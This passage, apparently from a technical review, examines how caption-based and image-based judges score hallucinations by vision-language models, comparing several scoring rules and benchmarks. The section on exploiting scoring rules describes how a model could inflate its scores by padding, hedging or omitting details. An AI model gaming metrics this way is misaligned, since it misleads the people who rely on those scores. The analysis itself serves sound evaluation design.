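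Zou and colleagues, who found that including the image made little difference overall, also looked at which answers judges preferred. In the park example, the question asked for the park's name. One answer correctly said the name wasn't visible, while the other gave a name and said it was inscribed on the bench. The judge chose the second. Yet when the researchers asked the same model directly, it answered that the image didn't show the name. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o's accuracy was 59 points lower when the more informative answer was wrong than when it was right. Removing the image made this bias worse.

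Plausible text can sway a judge even when the judge has the image and knows the answer. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 14 judges rate right and wrong answers to 180 questions about charts, medical images and images likely to provoke hallucinations. The judges saw each answer either alone or with a supporting explanation.

| | Answer alone | With a plain explanation |
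|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% |
| Right answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% |

Deliberately persuasive explanations had no more effect than plain ones. Generic filler made the judges slightly more likely to reject an answer, and an explanation borrowed from a different question made them much more likely to. So the judges accepted more answers because the explanations fitted those answers, not because they added words.

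Cai and colleagues analyse this with signal detection theory, which separates a judge's ability to tell right from wrong answers from its general willingness to accept. They measure the first as

d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected),

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. On average the explanations made judges more willing to accept, with no clear change in d′. Replacing a strict rule with a lenient one has the same effect on unmentioned claims. The judge goes from rejecting both the true and the false ones to accepting both, and d′ stays at zero because its two terms remain equal.

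In a further test, Cai and colleagues used 120 questions about everyday scenes. Each wrong answer named a plausible object that was in the picture but wasn't the one asked about. Twelve judges rejected an average of 73.0% of these answers when they stood alone and 57.5% when they came with an explanation. The strongest judges changed little. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 92.5% to 90.8% and GPT-5.4 from 85.8% to 81.7%. This is some reason to expect less trouble from current judges, but only if they can check the image. When Cai and colleagues gave 11 judges a blank image, d′ fell in 40 of the 44 combinations of judge and type of explanation.

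Other evidence suggests that caption-based judging can help with hallucinations. Dai and colleagues had five text-only reward models, supplied with captions, vote on which of two answers was better. They used an example for the first stage of training only if at least four of the five agreed with one another and with GPT-4o, which had the image. When they removed the text-only models from a version trained on that stage alone, its accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 49.8% to 46.5% on hallucination questions and from 56.1% to 48.7% on general questions. Caption-based judging therefore contributed something on hallucinations, though less than on general questions. But GPT-4o's vote could exclude any example, so the text-only models never had to catch an invention on their own.

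In the other result, judges mistook honest responses for inventions. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) studied models that received blank or wrong images, and had people audit 420 responses. A text-only judge classed 41 of them as inventions although people thought the model had acknowledged the problem. One of these was an honest description of a black image. A second judge, which had a short caption, made a similar mistake with 22 honest descriptions of the wrong image. A judge that can't see the image can therefore reject true statements as easily as it accepts false ones, depending on what the prompt has led it to expect.

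To measure the missing number, researchers could take photographs of kitchens without refrigerators, caption them in the usual way, and add a refrigerator to an otherwise correct description of each. They could then add a piano instead and compare how often the judge passed each version. If the argument from plausibility is right, the judge should pass the descriptions with refrigerators far more often. Photographs of kitchens that do have refrigerators would show whether the judge could tell true claims from false ones.

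### The case for lenient scoring

One can accept all this and still defend lenient scoring on the grounds that inventions are a minority. With p again as the share of claims that are true, accepting every unmentioned claim makes fewer errors than rejecting them all as long as the mention rate r is below the break-even rate, (2p − 1)/p.

Chen and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of p for objects. By CHAIR's count, their six models hallucinated between 15% and 26% of the objects they mentioned, which puts p between 0.74 and 0.85. The break-even mention rate is then 0.65 for the least accurate model and 0.82 for the most accurate. Lenient scoring makes fewer errors on these objects when captions mention a smaller share of the real ones than that. CHAIR also overcounts hallucinations, so the true values of p are probably higher, which strengthens the defence further.

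But a judge can make fewer errors overall and still miss nearly every invented detail. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, 950 of them true. The caption confirms 60% of the true claims and contradicts 20% of the false ones.

| Rule | True claims rejected | False claims accepted | Overall error | Share of false claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 380 | 0 | 38% | 0% |
| Lenient | 0 | 40 | 4% | 80% |

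A developer could correctly report that the lenient judge was 96% accurate even though it missed four out of five hallucinations. With c again as the chance that the caption contradicts a false claim, lenient scoring's overall error is (1 − p)(1 − c), while the share of false claims it accepts is 1 − c. Only the overall error depends on p, so it shrinks towards zero as models improve, even if the judge gets no better at catching inventions.

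The comparison can reverse if true claims and false claims count equally as groups. Strict scoring gets a share r of the true claims and all of the false ones right, for an average of (1 + r)/2. Lenient scoring gets all of the true claims and a share c of the false ones right, for an average of (1 + c)/2. Strict scoring has the higher average whenever r is greater than c, whatever the value of p. In the example, it averages 80% and lenient scoring averages 60%. Strict scoring also does better for refrigerators, because captions sometimes mention a real one but almost never say that one is absent. For breeds the two rules roughly tie, since r and c are about equal, and for default colours lenient scoring can do better.

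Published averages can hide failures in the same way. In the benchmark where GPT-4o agreed with people 66% of the time, the more informative answer was the wrong one in only 32% of cases. Together with the 59-point gap, this implies that GPT-4o chose correctly about 85% of the time when the more informative answer was right and about 26% of the time when it was wrong. When Zou and colleagues rebalanced the benchmark to make the two situations equally common, the judges' accuracy dropped to around 55%. In Cai and colleagues' main test, explanations reduced the rejection rate for wrong answers by about 13 points, but overall accuracy fell by less than two points because the judges also rejected fewer right answers.

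When ranking models, the kind of mistake matters as well as the number. Suppose one model gets 10% of its claims wrong, all of them plausible additions, and captions contradict only 5% of these errors. Another gets 5% wrong, mostly miscounts and wrong colours, and captions contradict 80% of those. The first model is 90% accurate and the second 95%, but lenient scoring gives the first 99.5% and the second 96%.

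## Labelling claims as unverifiable, and scoring them

Many pipelines let the judge give a third verdict, such as "neutral", "uncertain" or "not given", when it can't tell whether a claim is true or false. With such a label, the judge in the puppy illustration could have recorded that the caption doesn't specify the breed without deducting four points. But researchers use these labels for quite different situations, and they still have to decide how much credit an unsettled claim gets.

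### Three meanings of "unverifiable"

Suppose that one of the four puppies has its back to the camera. An answer about the photograph might include any of these sentences:

- "One wears a red collar." The caption doesn't settle this, but the photograph does.
- "The one facing away has its mouth open." Neither the caption nor the photograph settles this.
- "There may be a cat behind them." Here the answer itself expresses doubt, whatever the caption and the photograph contain.

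*RefChecker* (2024), a tool for checking what language models write, breaks an answer into claims that each state a relation between two things, and compares each claim with a reference text. It labels a claim "entailment" if the claim follows from the reference, "contradiction" if it conflicts with the reference, and "neutral" if the reference isn't enough to verify it, as with the claim about the collar. SNLI's neutral label has the same meaning.

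*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls claims like the one about the mouth extrinsic hallucinations. An object is an extrinsic hallucination if the image can't confirm it, and an intrinsic hallucination if the image shows that it is wrong or absent. The survey's extrinsic examples are letters in a drawer and a fan on a roof, neither of which the picture shows. It counts both kinds as hallucinations, even though the drawer may well contain letters.

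Hsu and colleagues label expressions of doubt "hedged". They don't treat a hedged mention as an assertion, but they acknowledge that this is a convention and that "possibly a bird" could also be read as a weak claim. One of their results gives that reading some support. They trained a classifier on the internal states of a language model that was not given the image, then used it to score hedged mentions. For four fairly recent vision-language models, it scored a hedged mention of an absent object as more suspicious than one of a present object 61% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These models evidently word their doubts a little differently when the object is absent. For the older LLaVA-1.5, the classifier did no better than chance.

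### How a gap in the caption becomes a fault in the answer

A scorer can reasonably mark down the claim about the mouth, because the model had no grounds for it. The model could see the collar, so the claim about it is "unverifiable" only because the caption leaves out that detail. A developer who counts every "unverifiable" claim as a hallucination treats both claims as faults in the answer.

The two meanings are easy to confuse because they coincide in many text tasks. When a model summarises a document and the judge has the same document, any claim the judge can't verify is also one the model couldn't have learned from it. When the judge has a short caption instead of the photograph, the survey's definition of an extrinsic hallucination covers claims about the collar, the breed and almost everything else in the picture, as well as the hidden mouth.

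Both meanings occur in one project, *ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024), a metric for hallucinated objects. A language model lists the objects in a description and in its reference captions, and an object detector adds any others it finds in the image. ALOHa then pairs the description's objects with the reference objects and scores each pair by similarity in meaning. The description's overall score is its lowest pair score. In one example, a description correctly mentioned a "cloudy sky", which scored only 0.45 because the references were incomplete. This capped the description's score at 0.45, although annotators had found nothing wrong with it.

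A middling score can indicate that the references don't establish a building's height, but it can't distinguish a tall building from a low one. ALOHa gave the phrase "tall building" the same score, 0.59, in two other descriptions. The annotators accepted one of these descriptions. In the other, the building had only one storey and they marked "tall" as a hallucination.

Petryk and colleagues gave annotators the images and asked them to select every word that the image didn't necessarily support, including words that were impossible to check. Their example is "The child is smiling" when the image shows only the back of the child. Marking such words is fair, since the model that wrote the description had only the same image. But the annotators marked uncheckable words and false words in the same way, so the labels don't show how many of the marked words were false.

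### What different rules do with unsettled claims

*Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2023) introduced M-HalDetect, a dataset with four labels. Annotators looked at 4,000 COCO images and labelled passages in four InstructBLIP descriptions of each. They could mark a passage as accurate, inaccurate or "analysis", which covers subjective remarks such as one about the vibrancy of urban life. Implausible analysis counted as inaccurate. The fourth label, "unsure", was a last resort for annotators who couldn't choose among the other three.

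Gunjal and colleagues dropped the "unsure" label when they converted these annotations into labels for whole sentences. They counted a sentence as inaccurate if any part of it was marked unsure, so an annotator's uncertainty was recorded as an error by the model. Words that annotators left unmarked counted as accurate by default. The two defaults treat missing judgements in opposite ways, though neither is unreasonable for a large dataset.

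The guide for *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* counts the claim that a beach is "in Thailand" as a hallucination when the image can't confirm it, and applies the same rule to claims about people. Annotators should mark "teacher" in "The man is a teacher" as a hallucination unless the image makes his job very clear, for example by showing him in front of a classroom of students. They should accept the claim that a man looks sad because he lost his job if his face looks sad and the picture includes a termination notice and a box of office belongings.

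The paper is less consistent about doubt. Its main text describes expressions of uncertainty as desirable and not to be marked, but the guide tells annotators to leave the words of doubt unmarked and still check the claim they qualify. An annotator following the guide could therefore still mark "Thailand" in "this might be a beach in Thailand".

*SAVAA* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reducing hallucinations, uses the opposite rule. Its judge, GPT-5-mini, is given the image and marks a word as hallucinated only if the image clearly contradicts it. The judge is instructed not to mark words that are plausible given the image, even if they are missing from the image's annotations, or words that the image can neither confirm nor rule out.

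The rule was introduced because a benchmark flagged words missing from its annotations. For one beach photograph, it flagged "rocks" and "clouds", although small rocks were visible and the description had called the sky cloudless. GPT-5-mini flagged neither word and found a real error, a striped shirt described on a child whose upper body was bare. Accepting "rocks" corrects for a gap in the annotations, but the instruction not to flag uncertain words also excuses claims that the model had no way of knowing. The ALOHa annotators would count the smile on the child seen from behind as a hallucination, while this judge would not, although both have the image. The judge in *ClaimDiff-RL*, which also sees the image, can instead call a claim "ambiguous".

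OpenCHAIR, a successor to CHAIR that isn't limited to 80 kinds of object, leaves uncertain objects out of its hallucination rate. As *AdaIAT* (2026) describes it, a language model labels each object in a description real, hallucinated or uncertain. The rate is the number of hallucinated objects divided by the total number of hallucinated and real ones.

Omni-Cloze, the benchmark from *Omni-Captioner*, also has a label for missing details, "Not Given", but it marks details in the reference that the tested model left out, while "neutral" in *RefChecker* marks details in the answer that the reference left out. The benchmark has passages about video clips, each with 30 blanks. The tested model describes the clip, and a language model then uses the description to fill in each blank with one of four possible answers or "Not Given". If the passage asks for the colour of a shirt and the description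 doesn't mention it, the right choice is "Not Given".

| Source of the rule | Label or instruction | When it applies | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RefChecker* | "neutral" | the reference can't verify the claim | a category of its own |
| ALOHa's annotators | select the word anyway | the image can't settle the word | counts as a hallucination |
| M-HalDetect | "unsure" | the annotator can't choose a category | the sentence counts as inaccurate |
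| *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* | mark the added fact | the image can't verify it | counts as a hallucination, unless it is a plausible inference |
| *SAVAA* | leave the word unmarked | the image can't settle the word | no penalty |
| OpenCHAIR | "uncertain" | the judge can't decide | dropped from the rate |
| Omni-Cloze | "Not Given" | the model's description omits the detail | lowers accuracy, but isn't a hallucination |

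### Ten claims and four scores

Return to a text-only judge that labels every claim correctly. An answer makes ten claims, of which the caption supports six, contradicts one and leaves three unmentioned. Two of the unmentioned claims are true, and the caption has no mistakes, so eight of the ten claims are true and the answer's true precision is 0.80. There are four obvious ways to score it:

- Strict scoring gives the three unmentioned claims no credit: 6/10 = 0.60.
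- Lenient scoring gives them full credit: 9/10 = 0.90.
- Dropping them leaves six supported claims out of seven: 6/7 = 0.86.
- Half credit adds one and a half points to the six: 7.5/10 = 0.75.

Suppose instead that all three unmentioned claims are false. The answer then contains two more false claims than before, and its true precision falls to 0.60. But the caption and the labels are the same, so none of the four scores changes.

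| | All three true | Two true | None true |
|---|---|---|---|
| True precision | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Strict | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Lenient | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Dropped | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Half credit | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Labelling claims as unverifiable shows a developer how many claims the judge can't check, which a single score hides, but it doesn't help the judge check them. Any rule that turns the labels into a single score must assume a value for q, the share of unmentioned claims that are true. Half credit sets q to 1/2, midway between strict and lenient scoring.

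Dropping the unmentioned claims implicitly assumes that they are as accurate as those that can be checked against the caption. In the example, six of the seven checked claims are true, which gives a score of 0.86. Applying the same accuracy to the 30% of claims that are unmentioned gives 0.60 + 0.30 × 6/7, which is also 0.86.

The earlier symbols show when that assumption holds. With p as the share of true claims, r as the mention rate and c as the chance that the caption contradicts a false claim, the average score after dropping unmentioned claims is

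pr / (pr + (1 − p)c).

This equals p only if r and c are equal, as they roughly are for breeds. For extra objects, c is close to zero, so the score approaches 100% whatever the model does. In the earlier example, dropping the unmentioned claims would give the model a perfect score on both giraffes and collars, although it invented 20 of each.

### Reporting the range

For the ten claims, the caption text supports only a range of precision, from 0.60 (the strict score) to 0.90 (the lenient score), because the caption doesn't mention 30% of the claims. A developer who has checked similar claims against their images can add a best estimate within this range, provided that readers can see where it came from.

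Unlike a confidence interval, the range doesn't shrink as the benchmark grows. If a model makes 1,000 claims in the same proportions, the range is still 0.60 to 0.90. Sampling error adds to this. If the claims were independent, a 95% margin would widen the range to about 0.57 to 0.92. Claims in the same answer usually aren't independent, so the real margin would be somewhat wider. With 100,000 claims, the margin would almost disappear, but the range would still be 0.30 wide.

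Reporting the range separately for different kinds of claim would also help. A model might have a narrow range for the main objects and a very wide one for textures and positions, and an overall figure would not show this difference.

Some claims would remain unverifiable even if the judge looked at the photograph. If one of the three unmentioned claims were about the mouth of the puppy facing away, the judge could check the other two against the photograph, leaving a gap of 0.10. This remaining gap is worth reporting separately because it measures how often the model asserts things it couldn't have seen, while the rest of the original gap measures how much the caption leaves out.

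### How reliably people and models apply the label

Most figures on agreement are for related judgements, such as whether a text contains any hallucination. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, three people judged each item. Their agreement on whether it contained a hallucination was 0.41 for randomly chosen model outputs and 0.57 for mistakes written by people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With only two options, this means any two annotators agreed on roughly 70% of the model outputs and 78% of the human-written items. Some disagreements must come from errors that one person overlooked. Others probably come from the rule about unverifiable facts, which leaves annotators to decide how much a picture supports.

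Relabelling SNLI's neutral sentences comes closer to testing the label itself, and the researchers often disagreed there too. Training annotators may help. Petryk and colleagues first hired crowdworkers, but the annotations were not good enough, so they trained experts to label the test data instead.

People and models agree better about whether an answer expresses doubt, which they can judge from its words alone. Hsu and colleagues had two people relabel 250 object mentions that GPT-4o had labelled. Where they agreed with GPT-4o about whether a mention was an assertion, they usually also agreed about its type. This agreement was 98.9% for denials but 82.6% for hedges, the lowest of any type. "No cars are visible" is plainly a denial, while phrases like "what appears to be" can express real doubt or just be a habit.

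Less is known about how language models judge whether the evidence settles a claim. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* tested Gemma 3, which saw each image and chose among five types of hallucination and "no hallucination". Its choice counted as correct if it matched any annotator's. It was correct for 66% of the human-written items and for 46% to 57% of the outputs of five vision-language models. However, its prompt described hallucinations as contradictions of the image and left out the guide's rule about unverifiable facts. The model and the annotators therefore applied different standards, which may explain some of their disagreement.

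A judge can also add evidence that isn't in the captions, as GPT-3.5 did with about 3% of the objects it listed for ALOHa. In one case, it added a "dining table" to the reference objects, and a table that annotators had marked as a hallucination then got a score of 0.74.

Labelling mistakes can make the range wrong. In the ten-claim example, suppose the judge labels the two true unmentioned claims "contradicted", as GPT-4 did with the wine glass that its descriptions omitted. The range becomes 0.60 to 0.70, which excludes the true precision of 0.80. Before publishing such ranges, a developer should check a sample of the judge's labels against the captions, which doesn't require the images.

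### How each scoring rule can be exploited

Adding an unmentioned claim to an answer moves its score towards the credit such claims get. If a model adds ten invented details that the caption doesn't mention to the version of the ten-claim answer with eight true claims, true precision falls from 0.80 to 0.40, but the lenient score rises from 0.90 to 0.95. The strict score falls from 0.60 to 0.30, but it would fall by the same amount if all ten details were true. Strict scoring therefore rewards a model for keeping to what captioners usually mention. If the model deleted the three unmentioned claims from the original answer, two of which are true, its strict score would rise from 0.60 to 0.86.

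Half credit for unverifiable claims discourages padding in good answers but encourages it in bad ones. Ten invented claims lower the padded answer's score from 0.75 to about 0.63, but they would raise the score of an answer with two supported and eight contradicted claims from 0.20 to 0.35.

If the scorer drops claims about details the caption doesn't mention, adding invented details of that kind doesn't change the score. A model can still raise its score by replacing claims that can be checked against the caption with ones that can't. For example, if the answer replaced its one contradicted claim with an equally false one about something the caption omits, its score would rise from 0.86 to 1.

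A judge that doesn't penalise claims the image can't settle, like the one in *SAVAA*, creates an incentive for models to fill their descriptions with moods and motives. M-HalDetect provides some evidence that this can happen. Gunjal and colleagues trained a model to score descriptions, and one version merged the "analysis" class with "accurate". That version gave low scores to hallucinations but very high scores to analysis, so it favoured descriptions with more subjective commentary. To choose among descriptions, they used the version that kept analysis as a separate class, because it had less of this problem.

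Scorers can also be too generous or too harsh when a description expresses doubt. ALOHa ignores any object that a description presents as uncertain. In one example, it penalised a description for a baseball player and a bat, but not for a catcher, an umpire and a bass drum, because the description presented those three as uncertain. When a description offers alternatives, such as "a fork or knife", ALOHa scores only the best match. Both rules are fair when a model is uncertain, but a model could also use them to avoid penalties by putting "possibly" before every object or listing several guesses.

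CHAIR and THRONE create the opposite incentive. Hsu and colleagues found that the two metrics counted 49% to 62% of hedged mentions as hallucinations, depending on the metric and the model. A developer could therefore lower a model's measured hallucination rate by training it to hedge less, even if it invented just as many objects. Under the guide in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, a model can't avoid a penalty by adding "possibly", because annotators check the hedged claim itself. But they mark a false guess the same way whether or not it was hedged, so hedging doesn't improve the model's score either.

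A model can lower its hallucination rate on Omni-Cloze by leaving things out. The rate is the share of all blanks that get a wrong answer, and a description that mentions almost nothing leaves nearly every blank as "Not Given". The last column of the table, calculated from the published figures, gives the rate among only the blanks that the description addressed.

| Model | Correct | Not Given | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of blanks addressed |
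|---|---|---|---|---|
| video-SALMONN-13B | 3.3% | 95.5% | 1.3% | 28% |
| VideoLLaMA 2-7B | 6.6% | 92.0% | 1.4% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.6% | 51.1% | 5.2% | 11% |
| Omni-Captioner-7B | 56.4% | 33.2% | 10.4% | 16% |

Video-SALMONN-13B had the lowest published hallucination rate but was wrong most often about the details it did mention. Dropping the "Not Given" blanks is legitimate here because they contain no claim by the model. It wasn't legitimate to drop the unmentioned claims in the ten-claim example, since the model had made those claims and nobody had checked them.

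Accuracy is the benchmark's main score, and terse models do very badly on it, so a developer can't get a high score by making a model output nothing. Longer descriptions are safer because they fill more blanks, and the benchmark doesn't penalize invented details that no blank covers. *Omni-Captioner* reports a correlation of 0.91 between accuracy and human ratings across seven models, but people rated how detailed the descriptions were, so the correlation doesn't show that the benchmark would detect such inventions.

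## Settling unmentioned details with the image or a fuller caption

No scoring rule can tell the real collar from the invented cat, because the caption mentions neither. Telling them apart requires more evidence, either from the image or from more text. A model that sees the image can check every claim, or only the claims the caption leaves open. The extra text can be a longer caption, a caption written for the question, or answers to follow-up questions.

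### MMHal-Bench with and without the image

MMHal-Bench originally gave its judge, GPT-4, only a list of object names and a human-written answer. Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, used the benchmark to compare ways of training LLaVA-1.6 on pairs of better and worse answers. Some scores looked wrong to them, so they checked two models' wins and losses by hand and disagreed with the judge in 21 of 96 cases (about 22%).

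GPT-4 had made mistakes in both directions. It marked a correct description of four people as a hallucination, as in the earlier case of the two adults and two children. In another case, the question asked the model to compare two views of a backpack. The human-written answer described the inside and outside of the bag, but the model described a top view and an invented side view. GPT-4 found no hallucination and gave the model's answer 4 out of 6. Amirloo and colleagues also thought GPT-4 often underrated how helpful an answer was.

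The 22% comes from one comparison of two models, so it isn't a general error rate for caption-based judging. The paper doesn't break it down into wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers.

Amirloo and colleagues made a new version, MMHalBench-Vision, in which they gave GPT-4o the image along with the same text and kept the prompt and scoring. The judge could now check answers against the image, as the prompt's definition of a hallucination requires. The table shows average scores out of 6 for four versions of LLaVA-1.6-7B.

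| Further training | GPT-4, text only | GPT-4o, with the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 | 2.75 |
| On ready-made pairs of answers | 3.16 | 3.07 |
| On its own answers, ranked by a larger model | 2.88 | 2.94 |
| On a mixture of both | 2.83 | 3.10 |

The mixture ranked last when the judge had only text and first when it had the image. Of the nine trained versions of this model in the paper's main results, only three beat the untrained model under the text-only judge, but eight did when the judge had the image. A developer relying on the text-only scores would have concluded that most of the training did harm.

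Small differences in these scores mean little, because the benchmark has only 96 questions and the paper lists the untrained model's text-only score as 2.95 in one place and 3.06 in another. The lead of 3.10 over 3.07 could easily be noise, but noise is a less likely explanation for the mixture's rise from below the untrained model to well above it.

It is less clear that the image caused the change, because the judge also changed from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. If the text-only judge had been penalising extra detail, models that mention more would have gained most from the switch. The results loosely fit this. When asked to describe COCO images, the mixture mentioned 75% of the labelled objects, against 68% for the untrained model, and it gained 0.27 points while the untrained model lost 0.20. But the version trained on ready-made pairs mentioned 73% and lost 0.09. Amirloo and colleagues compared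 the scores with their own judgements and say the new ones reflected real hallucinations better, but they don't give an error rate for the new judge.

### Giving credit for details beyond the reference

An image check can also give a model credit for correct details missing from the reference caption. *Painting with Words* (Ye, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes such a check in DCScore, the metric for its benchmark DeCapBench. The benchmark uses 400 images with very detailed descriptions that people wrote with the help of models.

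DCScore works in three steps. A language model splits the description under test into its smallest self-contained statements, while people do the same for the reference. Next, a language model matches the two sets. Finally, GPT-4o decides whether each statement in the description is correct according to the image or the reference. Precision is the share of statements that pass. Recall is

(matched + extra) / (reference + extra),

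where "matched" is the number of statements that match the reference, "reference" is the number of statements in it, and "extra" is the number of correct statements that it lacks.

Suppose a reference has ten statements. A description matches six of them, adds four correct details and invents two. Its precision is 10/12, or 83%, compared with 50% under strict scoring. Its recall is 10/14, or 71%, compared with 60% if only the matches counted.

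Oddly, the recall formula allows a description to score higher without covering any more of the reference. If the description added 30 more correct details about the texture of the rug, its recall would rise to 40/44, or 91%, although it would still omit the same four things from the reference, possibly including the puppies.

Ye and colleagues compared DCScore with human ratings of 500 descriptions. Taking account of details the reference omits raised the correlation modestly, from 0.615 to 0.661. It also improved two measures of how well DCScore ranked the descriptions, but worsened a fourth measure, of how closely the scores matched the ratings numerically.

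DCScore still needs a good reference. When the references were short COCO-style captions, its correlation was only 0.547, compared with 0.650 for captions written by GPT-4o and 0.661 for those written by people. GPT-4o checked statements against the image in all three cases, but that check covers only what a description includes, so the metric needs the reference to detect omissions.

### Judges that treat the reference as a guide

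Newer judges often receive both the image and a reference, and rely on the image when the two disagree. *VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a judge to supply a training reward. The judge looks for facts in the reference that the description omits or contradicts, then checks each apparent problem against the image. It therefore doesn't penalize a model for correctly calling the rug grey if the reference mistakenly describes it as light blue.

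The invented cat falls outside both searches, since the reference doesn't mention a cat. In Lu and colleagues' mathematical model, the judge detects an error only if it concerns something that the reference covers. Suppose an image contains 100 facts, the reference covers 20 of them and the description has three errors. If the errors fall at random, the chance that all three escape is

(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) ≈ 0.51.

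The true chance is probably higher, because models tend to invent the kinds of details that captions leave out. The judge therefore scores invented details too leniently when the caption doesn't mention them, even though it is given the image. Its scores matched people's preferences between pairs of descriptions 61.1% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

In *MJ1* (2026), the judge first describes the image in writing. It then splits two competing answers into claims and marks each claim as consistent or inconsistent with its description. This order is meant to make it use the image early, because models pay less attention to an image as their own text grows longer. But the description is in effect a caption. If it omits the collar, the judge must again treat the collar as either false or unknown, and it has no verdict for unknown. The judge reads both answers before writing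 the description, so it can look for a collar, but reading about one may also lead it to report a collar that isn't there.

The judging prompt in *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning* (2026) supplies an image and five captions, and asks whether each caption asserts things "NOT visible in the image". A judge that reads the image accurately could then distinguish the claim about the collar from the claim about the cat. But the puppy is facing away from the camera, so a claim about its mouth counts against the caption even if the claim is true.

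### When the checking model is wrong

Checking details against the image avoids the caption's omissions, but the checking model can make its own mistakes. In an example from Zou and colleagues, Phi-4-Multimodal chose between two descriptions of a black cat on a black laptop. It preferred the one that called the laptop silver and praised it for mentioning the colour. When the model first wrote its own description, it called the laptop black and then chose correctly, so it had been able to see the colour.

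A checker that detects less in an image than the model it checks will reject correct details, just as strict scoring does. Lee and colleagues built a system that turns each claim in a description into a true-or-false question, asks a vision-language model the question, and rewrites the description without the claims that fail. They applied it to descriptions by GPT-4V. In the table, factuality is the share of claims that GPT-4o judged true from the image and a human-written reference. Coverage is the share of Lee and colleagues' detailed multiple-choice questions that the description answered.

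| Model that checked GPT-4V's claims | Factuality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 53.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 83.3 | 50.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 85.3 | 48.4 |
| InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | 82.1 | 53.5 |

All three checkers raised factuality, but the two LLaVA models also lowered coverage. Lee and colleagues explain that these two checkers classed many things as hallucinations that GPT-4V had in fact recognised. The models are old, but the problem will recur whenever a developer uses a weaker model to check a stronger one.

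The reference caption still helps a judge that has the image. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, a metric that used only the image had a rank correlation of 0.63 with human preferences, lower than both the caption-only FactScore and their own metric, which used the image and the caption. The gaps are small and the metrics differ in other ways, but the result doesn't support discarding the caption.

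### How much a longer caption helps

A developer who wants a text-only judge can give it a fuller caption. For *CAPEval* (2026), annotators described 300 images and were told to cover every element in five areas, including the main subjects, any written text and the photographic style. A second annotator reviewed each caption. The instructions also ruled out speculation, so if a caption doesn't mention a person's mood, the omission isn't evidence about that mood.

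Longer captions raise mention rates, but this helps some scoring rules more than others. The earlier hypothetical model makes 100 claims about collars, 80 of them true. Suppose that captions never mention a collar that isn't there and never say that a collar is absent.

| Share of real collars that captions mention | Strict scoring: real collars rejected | Lenient scoring: invented collars accepted |
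|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72 | 20 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 |
| 75% | 20 | 20 |
| 90% | 8 | 20 |

Longer captions don't help lenient scoring catch invented objects, because even a long caption hardly ever states that a puppy has no collar. A developer who pays for longer captions but keeps scoring leniently may therefore see no improvement on these errors. Strict scoring improves a great deal with longer captions, but it becomes the better rule only above the break-even rate of 75%. Both rules improve on breeds, because a longer caption that names the breed contradicts every wrong guess.

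No caption can mention every detail in an image. Even GPT-4V's very detailed captions and PROVE's 136-word captions left out a lot.

### Captions written for the question

A caption can more easily be complete about one subject than about a whole photograph. For *VisIT-Bench* (Bitton, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), people wrote a separate caption for each of 592 instructions about images. They saw the image and the instruction, and had to include enough detail for someone with only the text to carry out the instruction. If the question was whether a wheelchair user could enter a shop, for example, the caption described ramps and obstacles. The writers hadn't seen the answers the judge would later score, so they couldn't fit a caption to a particular claim.

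Bitton and colleagues also tested whether each caption was sufficient by giving GPT-4 the caption and the instruction without the image. Human reviewers judged its responses correct 87.3% of the time. They blamed the caption in 4.0% of cases and GPT-4 in 7.7%, and the researchers discarded both kinds of failure. When instructions involved several images, only 63.0% of responses were correct, mostly because GPT-4 made more mistakes.

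On 150 instructions with a single image, they repeated the test with general-purpose captions from the model BLIP-2. GPT-4's success rate was 31% with these captions and 91% with the captions written for the instruction. Some of this gap must come from people having written one set of captions and a 2023 model the other. A fairer test of the method would have had the same people write general captions too.

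GPT-4 then used the captions to judge which of two models had answered better. For 336 pairs on which five people all agreed, it made the same choice 93% of the time. These are the easiest pairs, and choosing the better answer doesn't require judging every claim.

The sufficiency test has a similar limit. One instruction asks for a country song title based on the advice printed on a jeep's wheel cover. The caption quotes the advice in full, so the judge can check whether a title fits it. But the caption doesn't give the jeep's colour, so if an answer adds that the jeep is red, the judge must again treat the missing detail as either false or unknown. A caption written for a question is more likely to mention the details the question asks about, but not much more likely to mention others that an answer might add.

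Some benchmarks accept this and score only what the question asks. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) uses a text-only judge to compare an answer with a reference answer and a list of criteria. It deliberately withholds the image or video so that the judge won't form its own opinion of the content, and it tells the judge to ignore "extra correct detail". Like other such exemptions, this one will probably cover invented details too. That is a reasonable compromise for measuring whether a model solved a problem, but it would be a poor way to measure hallucination.

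### Asking follow-up questions

A judge can also ask for missing evidence after reading the answer. If an answer mentions a red collar, the text-only judge could ask the captioning model, "What are the puppies wearing?" The reply becomes part of the caption. Although the judge never sees the image, this method still checks the image, because the captioning model has to look at it again.

A question such as "Is one of the puppies wearing a red collar?" reveals the claim, and *Catching Hallucinated Citations* found that a model shown a frame and a claim together tended to agree with the claim. An open question avoids this, but the reply may not mention the collar.

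Direct questions can still be useful. Lee and colleagues had LLaVA-NeXT describe images at length, then asked the same model about each object separately: "Is there a {} in the photo?" In random pairs of one invented and one real object, the invented one looked more doubtful 81% of the time when judged by these answers, 58% when judged by the model's confidence as it first wrote the words, and 62% when judged by a separate object detector. They suggest that the model relies increasingly on its own earlier text in a long description, and that a separate question removes that influence.

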